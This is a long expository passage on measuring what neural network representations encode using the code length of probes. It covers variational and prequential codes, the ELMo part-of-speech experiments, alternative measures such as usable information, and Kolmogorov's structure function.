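Code length differs from mutual information, the standard measure of how much the activations reveal about the labels, because it also depends on how complex the probe must be. Voita and Titov note that mutual information limits how many bits Alice can save on average. Scrambling the activations with an invertible function doesn't change that limit, but reaching it may then require a much more complex probe, which would increase the code length.

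### The variational code

Writing down a probe's weights, the most obvious way to send it, can take more bits than sending the labels without a probe. The largest probe in Voita and Titov's experiments on part-of-speech tags had 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 45 outputs, or about 2.1 million weights. At 8 bits per weight, it would take 16.6 million bits to describe, while the uniform code sends all 950,028 training labels in 5.2 million bits.

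The *variational code* avoids most of this waste by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Alice then trains a second distribution β, the approximate posterior, which gives every weight a spread as well as a central value. The code length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the expected number of bits for the labels. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, and it is the price of the probe.

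The formula comes from the *bits-back* argument. Alice draws her weights at random from β, using the bits of another message she wants to send as her random numbers. Sending the m weights to a precision of ε takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training to find β, then work out which random bits led her to these weights. This recovers −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) bits of the other message. Subtracting these bits cancels the precision and leaves a net length of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) bits, whose average over β is the divergence.

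For example, suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to encode. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it takes 6.6 bits, because Alice specifies one more decimal digit. A weight whose posterior equals its prior takes no bits. Training minimises the whole sum, so a weight becomes precise only if the precision removes more bits from the code for the labels than it adds to the code for the weights. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse networks, so training also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. The size of the remaining network is a second indication of how complex the probe had to be.

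### The prequential code

The *prequential code*, which Voita and Titov call the online code, transmits the labels without transmitting the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, the random seed, the training procedure and the points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n that divide the labels into blocks. They then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
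2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these labels. They use the same seed and procedure, so they get identical weights θ₁.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the second block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, Alice uses it for the next block, and so on until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe never has to predict a label from its own training data. In principle, Alice and Bob could retrain after every label, but large blocks save an enormous amount of computing. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far, so they need only ten rounds of training.

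The table gives an invented example with 1,000 binary labels, split into blocks that end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. In one version, the labels follow a rule that the probe can learn from the activations. In the other, they are mostly arbitrary, so the probe has to memorise them and improves only because some cases recur.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Rule: bits per label | Rule: bits | Memorised: bits per label | Memorised: bits |
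|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | nothing | 1 | 125 | 1 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 labels | 0.6 | 75 | 0.95 | 118.75 |
| 251–500 | 250 labels | 0.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 labels | 0.2 | 100 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Total | | | 400 | | 743.75 |

Suppose that in both versions a final probe, trained on all 1,000 labels, fits them so well that sending them with it would take just 50 bits. The probe's fit to the training data would then look equally good in both. But Alice couldn't use that probe, because Bob couldn't have trained it until he had every label. She had to send each block using what the probe had learned from the earlier ones, which took an extra 350 bits in the first version and about 694 in the second. Slow learning makes the code longer because each label sent before the probe has found the pattern takes nearly as many bits as it would without a probe.

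A rule learned from 125 labels reduces the number of bits needed to encode the other 875, whereas a memorised label helps only when the same case comes up again. The lookup table for the four-input network is an extreme case, where a prequential code would need about the full twelve bits for the free entries because none of them helps to predict the others.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the extra bits the *regret*, defined as the prequential code length minus the code length under the final model. They explain that the regret can stand in for L(M), the model's part of a two-part code, because Bob can train the final model himself once he has all the labels. A message that encodes only labels therefore gives him the model too. Blier and Ollivier made this argument informally in 2018, and Yang and colleagues prove a version of it for networks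 that fit their training labels almost perfectly. On average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights. In their experiments on two collections of small images, the regret also tracked the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, with correlations above 0.9.

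Voita and Titov use the same subtraction to estimate the complexity of probes, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it for neural networks in general. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the prequential code depends on the learning algorithm and contains no penalty for size. A probe with a million weights can therefore have a shorter code than one with a thousand if it learns the task from fewer examples. This is reasonable for a measure of complexity, because the number of weights is a poor guide to how complicated a function a network has learned.

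These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true description length of grammar. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rare test on data whose description length is known. The paper fine-tunes a language model on 128 arbitrary pairings, each with one of 16 labels, and varies the rule behind the labels so that it takes 4, 64, 128, 256 or 512 bits to specify. (In the 512-bit case, every label is a separate 4-bit draw.) The prequential estimates put the five cases in the correct order and were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true length, but only when later blocks could be coded with the original model whenever that gave a shorter code. The test concerned fine-tuning rather than probes, but it suggests that the order of prequential code lengths is more reliable than their exact size.

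### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with real tags and control tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The table gives their code lengths in kilobits. The last column gives the number of neurons that remained in the two hidden layers after training with the variational code.

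| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational | Prequential | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 | 33 and 49 |
| 0 | control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 | 214 and 137 |
| 1 | real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 | 55 and 35 |
| 1 | control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 | 272 and 260 |
| 2 | real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 | 75 and 41 |
| 2 | control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 | 308 and 481 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones. A random (control) tag depends only on the word, which the embedding layer identifies, but a real tag can also depend on the sentence ("run" may be a noun or a verb), and the embedding layer has no information about that. The code was still longer for the control tags, because the probe had to learn thousands of unrelated pairings of words and tags to reach its 96.3% accuracy. Code length therefore indicates that the embeddings represent parts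 of speech better than random tags, while accuracy alone would suggest the opposite. Voita and Titov write that the control code is twice as long, but the figures for layer 0 give a ratio of about 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the prequential code. In the other two layers, the control code is more than five times as long.

Control codes also get longer from layer to layer, presumably because individual words become harder to recognise as the network mixes in context. The objection from *Probing via Prompting* therefore applies to control code lengths as well as control accuracies, since both depend partly on the activations. But a code length for real tags can be compared with the uniform code, so it can be interpreted even without a control task.

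Voita and Titov also tested ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons each. For layer 0, the real tags had the shorter code in all ten settings, although accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight of them. The prequential code for the real tags ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits. The code for the control tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits and was longest for the smallest probes, which are bad at memorising. So the claim that code length is stable across probes holds for the real tags and for the comparison between real and control tags, but the number of bits can depend a lot on the probe.

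They also repeated the main experiment with five random seeds. Layers 1 and 2 had such similar accuracies on the real tags that the more accurate layer could change with the seed. Layer 1 was ahead with one seed, by 97.48% to 97.31%, and layer 2 was ahead with another, by 97.48% to 97.38%. Layer 1's code was clearly shorter with every seed. Code length is therefore the more repeatable measure, though nobody knows independently which layer represents parts of speech better.

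The two codes give similar lengths, which is some evidence that both measure a property of the data. A probe that can learn from few examples apparently also needs few precise weights. This agreement was not guaranteed, because Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes compress image labels much worse than prequential ones. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the earlier result. The prequential code has become the usual choice anyway, since it requires only an ordinary probe and several rounds of training.

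### Trained and random encoders

In their other experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the embedding layer. They used seven tasks and probes with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives accuracies for layer 1 and prequential code lengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, embeddings only | Code, trained | Code, random |
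|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 94.0% | 90.3% | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Types of name | 95.0% | 93.5% | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 91.9% | 84.4% | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9% | 90.7% | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations between two things | 75.2% | 69.1% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

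The trained layer has the shorter code in every row. For types of name, the accuracies differ by only 1.5 points, but the random layer's code is 30% longer. For types of phrase, adding the random layer's context to the embeddings saves just 6% of the bits, while adding the trained layer's saves half. Complex alignment maps gave misleading results in comparisons like these. Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks matched algorithms to random language models almost perfectly, and IIA included no penalty for the complexity of the map.

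On coreference, however, the second layer of the random network had a shorter variational code than the second layer of the trained network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The random network was only partly random, because it kept ELMo's trained embeddings. A completely random network would presumably have done worse.

### Finding gender, vowels and frequencies

Raw code lengths grow with the number of labels, so recent papers usually report them relative to the uniform code. Some divide the uniform length by the measured length and call the result *compression*. Others report the share of bits saved, or the average number of bits per label. The 400-bit message in the example above has a compression of 2.5, a saving of 60% and an average of 0.4 bits per label.

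Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used prequential probes to test whether "debiasing" removes information about gender from language models or only changes their output. They probed each layer of several models, including BERT and RoBERTa, for the gender of the people described in about 396,000 short biographies. They also probed networks of the same design with random weights as a baseline. In all the trained models, compression fell through the earlier layers, dropping below the random baseline at some point, and then rose to its highest value in the final layer.

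Most of the debiasing methods had little effect on this. In the final layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08 before debiasing. Applying counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the gendered words in the training text, to an already trained model lowered it to 20.34. Using the method from the start of training lowered it to 11.98. (The paper's formula for compression is inverted, but the values make sense only as the uniform code length divided by the measured one.) Zakizadeh and Pilehvar regard the drop to 11.98 as substantial, and sending the labels does take nearly twice as many bits. But a compression of 11.98 still saves 92% of the bits, compared with 96% before, so a probe could still learn to predict gender with a short code even after the most effective debiasing method. Fine-tuning the models to predict people's occupations reduced compression much more, often to below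 the random baseline.

In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), Astrach and Pinter looked for knowledge of speech sounds in small networks that had learned to inflect words in seven languages, for instance to turn "hug" into "hugged". They also tested where a network represents vowel harmony, the rule in languages such as Turkish and Hungarian that the vowels of a word must share certain features. Compression for harmony was high in the output of the encoder, which processes the whole word, but the corresponding features did not stand out in the vectors for individual sounds. This is expected, since harmony is a relation between sounds.

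When Astrach and Pinter shuffled the labels for individual sounds, compression was always below 1.0, meaning that the probe's code was longer than the uniform code. This can happen because a probe that has memorised earlier labels makes confident mistakes on later ones, which lengthen the code. The control suggests that the compression they measured with the real labels did not come from the probes alone. However, they weighted the loss to make up for rare labels, so their scores are only relative and the totals are apparently not literal numbers of bits. On individual sounds, networks trained only to copy words scored as well as the inflecting networks or better, which Astrach and Pinter think may be due to noise in the data.

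Researchers have also used code-length probes on models that don't process language. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) studied Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They fed it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and trained probes to identify each wave's frequency band from the model's activations. They kept updating one probe, mixing older examples into each update, which takes less compute than retraining a probe from scratch for each block. They report that the model's internal decoder layers preserve frequency information.

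Neither a short code nor an accurate probe shows that the model uses this information. Pagani and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which erases the linear information about a frequency band from one layer after another and measures how far the model's forecasts drift from the original frequency. Like interchange interventions, erasure changes the network, so its results can provide evidence about what the network does with the information.

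### Scoring explanations with a probe

All these studies probe a network's activations, but Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the same code to explanations. A *highlight explanation* scores each word or word fragment in a model's input by how much it contributed to the answer. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether these scores show where an answer came from. In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model learned in training that the answer is Newport, but the prompt contains a passage that places the club in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" therefore shows that the model used the passage, while "Newport" shows that it relied on its training.

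For each question, the researchers gave a small probe the five highest scores in the passage and trained it to predict which source the model had used. They trained the probe on the first 10% of the data, updated it after every ten further examples, and averaged the number of bits per example over ten random orderings. Another set of prompts contained two passages, and the probe had to predict which one had supplied the answer. The researchers also estimated the mutual information between scores and source, but noted that this estimate does not control for complexity and tends to overfit, so they added the code length.

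They compared four kinds of explanation on five language models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Feature ablation* blanks out one word at a time and measures the effect on the answer. *Integrated gradients* estimates the effect from the model's derivatives. The third kind uses the attention weights of a single attention head, a component that controls which earlier words the model draws on. The fourth, the researchers' own *MechLight*, uses the attention weights of the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival one.

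Feature ablation usually did best when a single passage contradicted the model's memory, though its results varied widely between models and datasets. MechLight came second in that setting, and did best when the passage was irrelevant to the question and when there were two passages. Integrated gradients and plain attention weights were of little use, even though both did well on standard tests of faithfulness. Code length and mutual information showed similar trends. The best result in these comparisons, MechLight's with two passages, removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used, as measured by mutual information.

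MechLight's lead calls for some caution because the method chooses its attention head differently for the two groups that the probe classifies. If the model answered from the passage, MechLight uses the head that most favours the passage's answer, and if the model answered from memory, it uses the head that most favours the remembered answer. Some of the bits that the probe saves may therefore come from this selection rather than from informative highlights, and the code length can't distinguish between the two.

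## What does a probe's code length depend on besides the representation?

The number of bits Alice needs depends on the activations, the number of labels she sends, and how she and Bob train their probe. Changing the number of labels or the training method can affect one layer's code proportionally more than another's, and can change which layer has the shorter code. A ranking of layers by code length therefore depends partly on the experimental setup.

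### More labels can reverse the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe a task in which each input is a string of random bits. The label is 1 if a secret set of positions in the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. They compare two representations of the input, the raw string and a noisy one-bit copy of the label.

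Suppose the string has 100 bits and the noisy copy is wrong 11% of the time. With the noisy copy, a probe calibrated to the error rate needs 0.5 bits per label, and more examples don't reduce this because there is nothing further to learn. With the raw string, each labelled example is an equation about which positions are secret. A probe that can solve these equations needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier equations don't determine and 0 bits for the rest. 100 independent equations determine the secret positions, so the probe's total never exceeds 100 bits.

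| Labels sent | Noisy copy: bits for next label | Noisy copy: total bits | Raw string: bits for next label | Raw string: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 100 |

The columns for the next label are learning curves, and the code length is the area under each curve. The curves cross at about 100 labels, but the total code lengths are not equal until 200. Between those points, the probe on the raw string already predicts perfectly but still has the longer code.

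The size of the data set can also change how the layers of a real network rank by code length. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with data sets of different sizes. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's.

They propose two measures that don't depend on the size of the data set. Both require the researcher to choose a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved. Let L(i) be the expected number of bits for a new label after training on i examples. The *surplus description length* is

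SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

and the *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to the tolerance:

εSC = min{n : L(n) ≤ ε}.

The surplus description length counts only the bits above the tolerance, so it stops growing once the probe is good enough (assuming that more data never makes the probe worse). If the data run out first, the researcher gets a lower bound and knows it is too early to rank the representations. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string has a surplus description length of roughly 90 bits and a sample complexity of slightly over 100, while both are infinite for the noisy copy. On the full ELMo data, the ordinary code was 24% longer for layer 2 than for layer 1, but layer 2's surplus description length was more than twice layer 1's.

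The ranking still depends on a number the researcher picks, the tolerance ε. If we raise ε to 0.6 bits, the noisy copy meets it immediately and has a surplus of zero, while the raw string has a surplus of roughly 40. But ε at least reflects what the researcher wants from a probe, whereas n is often just the number of labels available. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε.

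Setting ε to the lowest loss any predictor could achieve would avoid the choice. However, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) argue in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that the sum then grows without limit for a probe with continuous weights, because more data can always determine the weights a little more precisely.

A more recent variant, from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, is like the regret, but it scores the final model on new data instead of its training labels:

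EDL = (prequential code length) − n × (final test loss per label).

This needs no tolerance and no knowledge of the best possible loss, but it measures how much the probe learned, not how good the representation is. The noisy copy and a representation of pure noise both score zero because their probes have nothing to learn. Anyone using it to rank layers would also have to report the final test loss.

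### Every layer may hold the same information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection, which applies to accuracy as much as to code length.

1. The purpose of a probe is to find out how much information the activations R carry about a label T, which is the mutual information I(T; R).
2. The network computes R from the sentence S. By the *data-processing inequality*, computing a function of S cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
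3. Different sentences produce different activations, so in principle one could compute S from R. Applying the inequality to that computation gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
4. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S). The activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every layer that preserves the sentence, whether or not the network is trained. That result would measure how far a sentence determines its grammatical labels, which is a fact about language. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however large, because a weaker one only underestimates the mutual information.

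Step 2 is a theorem, but step 3 was an assumption in 2020. The proof by Sutter and colleagues covers transformers with random weights. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the usual design of language model, different prompts almost surely still produce different activations after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts that produced the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations by trying candidate words or word fragments at each position in turn until one reproduces the activations.

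That leaves step 1, which Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments give a reason to reject. They trained probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, using either the activations of a multilingual BERT or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. BERT's activations identify the word and its context, so they can't contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. They explain that the probes had too little data to learn the required functions. Their estimates therefore reflect what the probes learned, and they end the paper by calling for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*.

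A code length is one such definition. If two layers both preserve the whole input, the labels are equally uncertain given either layer, and this uncertainty adds the same number of bits to both codes. Any difference between the code lengths must then come from the cost of learning to extract the labels. So a shorter code for one layer doesn't mean that it contains more information about parts of speech. It means that a particular learner, with a particular amount of data, could extract them more cheaply. (ELMo's layer 0 is an exception, because it doesn't preserve the whole input.)

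Pimentel and Cotterell reach a similar position by making the amount of data part of the definition. Their *Bayesian mutual information* compares two predictors that have seen the same N labelled examples, one with access to the activations and one without:

I(R → T | N examples) = H(T | N examples) − H(T | R, N examples).

Each H is the average number of bits that the predictor needs for a new label. The difference is zero when N is zero, and it can become negative. With little data on grammatical dependencies, probes trained on BERT and similar models predicted labels worse than simple label frequencies did, because the models' high-dimensional vectors gave the probes many ways to overfit. Pimentel and Cotterell recommend plotting the difference against N instead of choosing a single data set size.

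### Bits for whom?

The table of code lengths for the secret positions assumed a probe that solves equations. Suppose Alice and Bob instead use logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the bits. If there are at least two secret positions, no single bit is correlated with the label, and the best weighted sum predicts no better than a coin toss. The raw string then takes at least 1 bit per label on average, and the noisy copy has the shorter code, whatever the size of the data set.

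Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence explicit. They define information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the average number of bits per label under the best predictor in V that sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the same quantity for the best predictor that doesn't. The *usable information*, or V-information, is

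I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For logistic regression, the noisy copy has 0.5 bits of usable information about the label and the raw string has none. If the probe family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and the raw string has 1 bit.

The definition resolves the paradox in Pimentel and colleagues' argument. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. Decryption creates usable information without adding mutual information, and a network's layers can do the same. A linear probe can therefore do better on a layer than on the raw input without violating the data-processing inequality.

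The theory doesn't determine which family of probes to use. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, uses linear classifiers because the model's own output step is linear. This is a good reason near the end of a network, but a weaker one in the middle, where the next layers can compute non-linear functions.

Usable information also doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs to find the best predictor in the family. Once V includes the equation solver, the raw string has its full 1 bit of usable information, whether the probe would need a hundred examples or a billion to find the secret positions. A prequential code is longer when the probe needs more examples, but it also depends on the order of the examples and on everything Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends using the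 same order in every experiment, or averaging over several. The variational code doesn't depend on the order, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) it depends strongly on the prior and on the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior.

A probe's design can make some of these choices matter less. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the need for an optimiser by using a linear decoder whose best weights have an exact formula. It then adds larger decoders that start from the linear solution, to see how much more they recover.

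In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) train several kinds of probe side by side and combine their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. A small probe can dominate at first, and a larger one can take over once there is enough data for it. With four kinds of probe, 100,000 labels and two changes of the best probe, not knowing the best sequence in advance adds at most about 37 bits to the code length, by their formula. In the example with secret positions, even a fixed half-and-half mixture of logistic regression and the equation solver would send all the labels in at most 101 bits. But someone has to think of including the equation solver, because mixing only logistic regressions won't help.

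Another option is to accept that code length depends on the probe. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) scores representation-probe pairs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue more generally that how much structure an object contains depends on the observer's computing power. For example, a short program can generate a long string of pseudorandom bits, but an observer with limited time who doesn't know the program's seed can't distinguish the string from coin tosses. On this view, even a better probe can't reveal a number of bits that is independent of the observer, so it is sensible to say which learner the number refers to.

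### A letter that makes no difference

Choosing the learner well doesn't help with labels that the network never uses, such as gender in the hypothetical neuron with no outgoing connections. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a task for which the label is known to be useless. A network receives two strings of the letters a and b and has to decide whether they start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random, always after the first letter. The c is unrelated to the right answer, so keeping track of it doesn't help the network.

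Ravichander and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20,000 of these pairs and probed its vector for each string. Probes of every size they tried predicted whether the string contained a c considerably better than chance. Their accuracy was lower when the network's vectors were smaller, perhaps because a small network has less room for irrelevant details. The study measured accuracy, but a code length would have had the same limitation.

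The same thing happened with English sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe predicted tense on new sentences with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, and with 82.9% accuracy in a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, the accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

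Current models also contain readable information that doesn't show up in their answers. *Represented but Ignored* finds that audio models hold linearly accessible information about a speaker's intonation but fail to use it. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a linear probe on the language model Qwen3.8 27B scored 66.7% on a three-way test of which words in a sentence are emphasised, but the model did not report this information when prompted. The second result is weaker evidence that the information is unused, since a model might use emphasis for something other than answering questions about it.

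### Which comparisons hold up?

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation seem difficult to make, but that researchers can make relative claims about how extractable a property is. The safest comparison changes only the activations and keeps the labels, their order, the kind of probe and the training procedure the same. The study of emphasis compares a later layer of Qwen with the model's embedding layer in this way.

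Code length, surplus description length and sample complexity all depend only on the learning curve. If one representation's curve lies below another's at every data set size, that representation has the shorter code for every n and is at least as good on the other two measures for every ε. If the curves cross, the ranking holds only for some values of n or ε, which a single code length does not show.

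Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy meets these conditions. If both networks preserve the whole input, then by the data-processing argument a shorter code for the trained one can't be due to extra information, so training must have arranged the information in a way that suits this learner. The comparison doesn't show which effect of training was responsible. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* adds random networks that keep a single property of the trained weights and randomise the rest.

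Code lengths for different labels are much harder to compare. If 95% of a property's examples have the same label, a code based on label frequencies alone takes 0.29 bits per label, a compression of 3.5 relative to the uniform code, without using the activations. A property with balanced labels has to be fairly easy to read from the activations to reach the same compression. Subtracting the code length of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies would correct for differences in those frequencies, but not for one property being easier to guess from the words themselves.

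Comparisons between data sets have a similar weakness. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates it on small transformers trained to pool the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between studies, which the input doesn't state. Garg probed for the total weight of the studies and scored the probes by R², the share of the variance they explained. R² was 0.64 on familiar data and fell to 0.40 on data in which the studies' own sampling errors mattered more.

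The probe's lower score on the new data came from the data rather than the representation. Garg calculated a floor and a ceiling for each score. The floor is the score achievable from the reported sampling errors alone, and the ceiling is the score achievable from the full input. By the data-processing inequality, no probe of the activations can beat the ceiling. The ceiling fell from 0.82 on the familiar data to 0.47 on the new data, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the new data.

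Garg then revisited four influential studies of language models, on geography, the board game Othello, truth, and the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up when compared with a floor computed from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others. For real models, though, researchers have to estimate the floor and the ceiling by training more predictors. If those predictors are too weak to find the true ceiling, the probe's share of the distance from floor to ceiling will look too high.

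## What does the structure function say about trading complexity for fit?

A code length is a single total, so it doesn't show how many of its bits describe the model and how many correct the model's errors. A probe that takes 300 bits to describe and 100 bits to correct has the same total as one that takes 100 bits to describe and 300 to correct. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed plotting the description bits and the correction bits against each other. He published only a few lines about the idea, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi later proved much of the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

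### Bits for the model and bits for the rest

In Kolmogorov's proposal, the data are a string x of 0s and 1s, and a model is any finite set S of strings that includes x. The set of all strings with 100 ones, for example, amounts to the hypothesis that x has 100 ones and is otherwise unremarkable. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then halts. Given the list, a sender needs another log₂|S| bits to state the position of x in it. The *structure function* gives the smallest number of position bits for each budget α of model bits:

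h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

The program and the position together form a two-part code for x. Its length can't be less than K(x), the length of the shortest description of x (up to a constant that depends on the machine), so h_x(α) is at least K(x) − α. This lower bound is a straight line with a slope of −1, called the *sufficiency line*. A model on the line is a *sufficient statistic*, because its two-part code is as short as the shortest description of x. The simplest of these models is the *minimal sufficient statistic*, and its complexity is the *sophistication* of x. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) explains sophistication as the amount of information needed to grasp all the regularities of the string. Grünwald and Vitányi call this the meaningful information in x; the remaining bits are noise.

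Suppose x has 1,000 symbols, 100 of them ones in no particular order, and the receiver knows its length. The table lists five models of x and the number of bits each takes under a simple code.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position of x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 symbols | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with at most 128 ones | 3.3 | 547.4 | 550.7 |
| Strings with exactly 100 ones | 10.0 | 464.4 | 474.4 |
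| One small part of the previous list | 210.0 | 264.4 | 474.4 |
| x itself | 474.4 | 0 | 474.4 |

The second model takes 3.3 bits because its limit is one of the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512. The third takes 10 bits because the count of ones is a number from 0 to 1,000. About 2^464.4 strings have exactly 100 ones. The fourth takes 200 more bits than the third because the sender divides the list of those strings into 2^200 equal parts and names the part that contains x.

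The curve of h_x therefore falls from 1,000 to about 464 within the first ten bits of budget, so each model bit saves an average of 54 position bits. The curve then has a corner, after which each extra model bit saves only one position bit, because the sender is just moving bits from the position into the model. It reaches zero at a budget of about 474 bits. The model at the corner is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its length, about 10 bits, is the sophistication of x. Models further right overfit, since they record the positions of particular 1s in x.

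### Other strings, other curves

Another string can have the same length and complexity of 474 bits but a very different curve. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe *antistochastic* strings, which have essentially no good model except themselves. For such a string, the curve falls by one bit for each bit of budget, from 1,000 to about 526, then drops to zero when the budget reaches 474, which is enough to describe the string itself. Its sophistication is 474 bits, compared with 10 for the string in the table.

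We can construct an antistochastic string by first listing all the sets that are simple enough and small enough to put the curve lower than this. Together, these sets contain too few strings to include every string of 1,000 symbols, and the first missing string in alphabetical order is antistochastic. Knowing how many programs of up to about 474 bits halt is enough to carry out this search. That number takes about 474 bits to write down, so the string's complexity is only about 474 bits.

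Tossing a coin would almost never produce such a string, because sequences of coin tosses have high complexity but are typical members of the set of all strings of their length, which is very simple. Kolmogorov called a string random in a merely negative sense if it has no short description, and positively random if its curve also reaches the sufficiency line early.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that almost every shape of curve occurs. If a curve starts no higher than the length of the string, reaches zero at K(x), and descends by at least one bit per bit of budget, then some string has that curve, to within an error that grows with the logarithm of the length (plus the bits needed to describe the curve). A curve can therefore have several steep drops. Bédard and Bergeron call the models at the bottom of these drops *minimal partial models*. Each captures a regularity that simpler models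 miss, but only the last is sufficient.

The error term matters for short strings. For a string of 1,000 symbols, log₂ n is about 10 bits, as many as the best model in the table takes. The example illustrates the definitions, but the theorems are informative only for much longer strings or for models that take many more bits.

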